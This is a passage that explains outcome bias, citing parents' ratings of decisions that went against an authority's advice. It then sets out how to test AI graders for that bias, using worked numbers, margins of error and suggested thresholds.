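Damnjanović and colleagues used all three versions. They asked parents to rate, from 1 to 7, four decisions to reject an authority's advice about a child.

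| Decision about | Good result | No result | Bad result | Shift after good result | Shift after bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 5.20 | 3.61 | 2.85 | +1.59 | −0.76 |
| School | 5.00 | 4.37 | 3.22 | +0.63 | −1.15 |
| Travel | 4.83 | 4.39 | 3.00 | +0.43 | −1.39 |
| Vaccination | 1.76 | 1.37 | 1.26 | +0.39 | −0.11 |

Success moved the rating more for sport, and failure moved it more for school and travel. The descriptions did not state the odds, so some of these shifts may reflect reasonable inferences about whether the parents had judged the risks well. Testing for outcome bias in the strict sense requires files that state all the odds.

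Different people should grade each version of a case, because someone who sees two versions may repeat their first grade. An AI grader can read each version in a separate session. The cases should be invented or very recent, so that their results aren't in the model's training data. The sentences that report the results should be equally long and vivid, and the version without a result can state that the result is not yet known.

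Suppose a developer tests two AI graders on a file that recommends holding out and gives the correct odds of 40%. Each grader scores each version of the file 63 times, from 0 to 10.

| | Good result | No result | Bad result | Gap between good and bad | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 5.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 1.4 | +0.16 |
| Grader B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.4 | −0.74 |

The average shift weights each change by how often it would occur. For Grader A, it is 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.4 = +0.16. If repeated grades of one version have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 0.35 for the gap and 0.3 for the average shift. Both gaps therefore exceed the margin of error, but Grader A's average shift does not and could be zero.

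The two graders are equally unfair to an individual adviser, because luck shifts the adviser's grade by 1.4 points under either one. In training, however, Grader A's errors largely cancel out over many runs, while Grader B would steadily teach a model to avoid risks, including those worth taking.

When graders score individual decisions, a gap between versions of more than half a point out of ten should cause concern. Half a point is about the smallest average gap in Baron and Hershey's experiments, and 63 grades per version are enough to detect it about 80% of the time if the standard deviation is one point. A smaller gap also matters if it changes who passes or who ranks first.

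For training, the developer should compare the average shift with the difference between the grades for right and wrong advice when the grader sees no result. If the file that recommends accepting gets 8.6 and the file that recommends holding out gets 4.6, the difference is 4 points. A reasonable limit for the shift is a tenth of that, or 0.4, which Grader B exceeds. When the two options are closer in value, the limit should be correspondingly lower. These thresholds are working rules, and a developer with more at stake can set stricter ones.

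The test should cover perhaps twenty files, including good recommendations that fail and at least one file with a gap in the record. In the earlier case of the unrecorded phone call, the adviser was equally likely to have heard good or bad news from a rival bidder. Suppose holding out deserves 9 points if the news was good and 4 if it was bad. A fair grader should give 6.5 without a result, about 7.3 after a success and about 5.3 after a failure. A grader that gives the same score whatever the result would pass every test where the file gives complete odds, but would get this one wrong.
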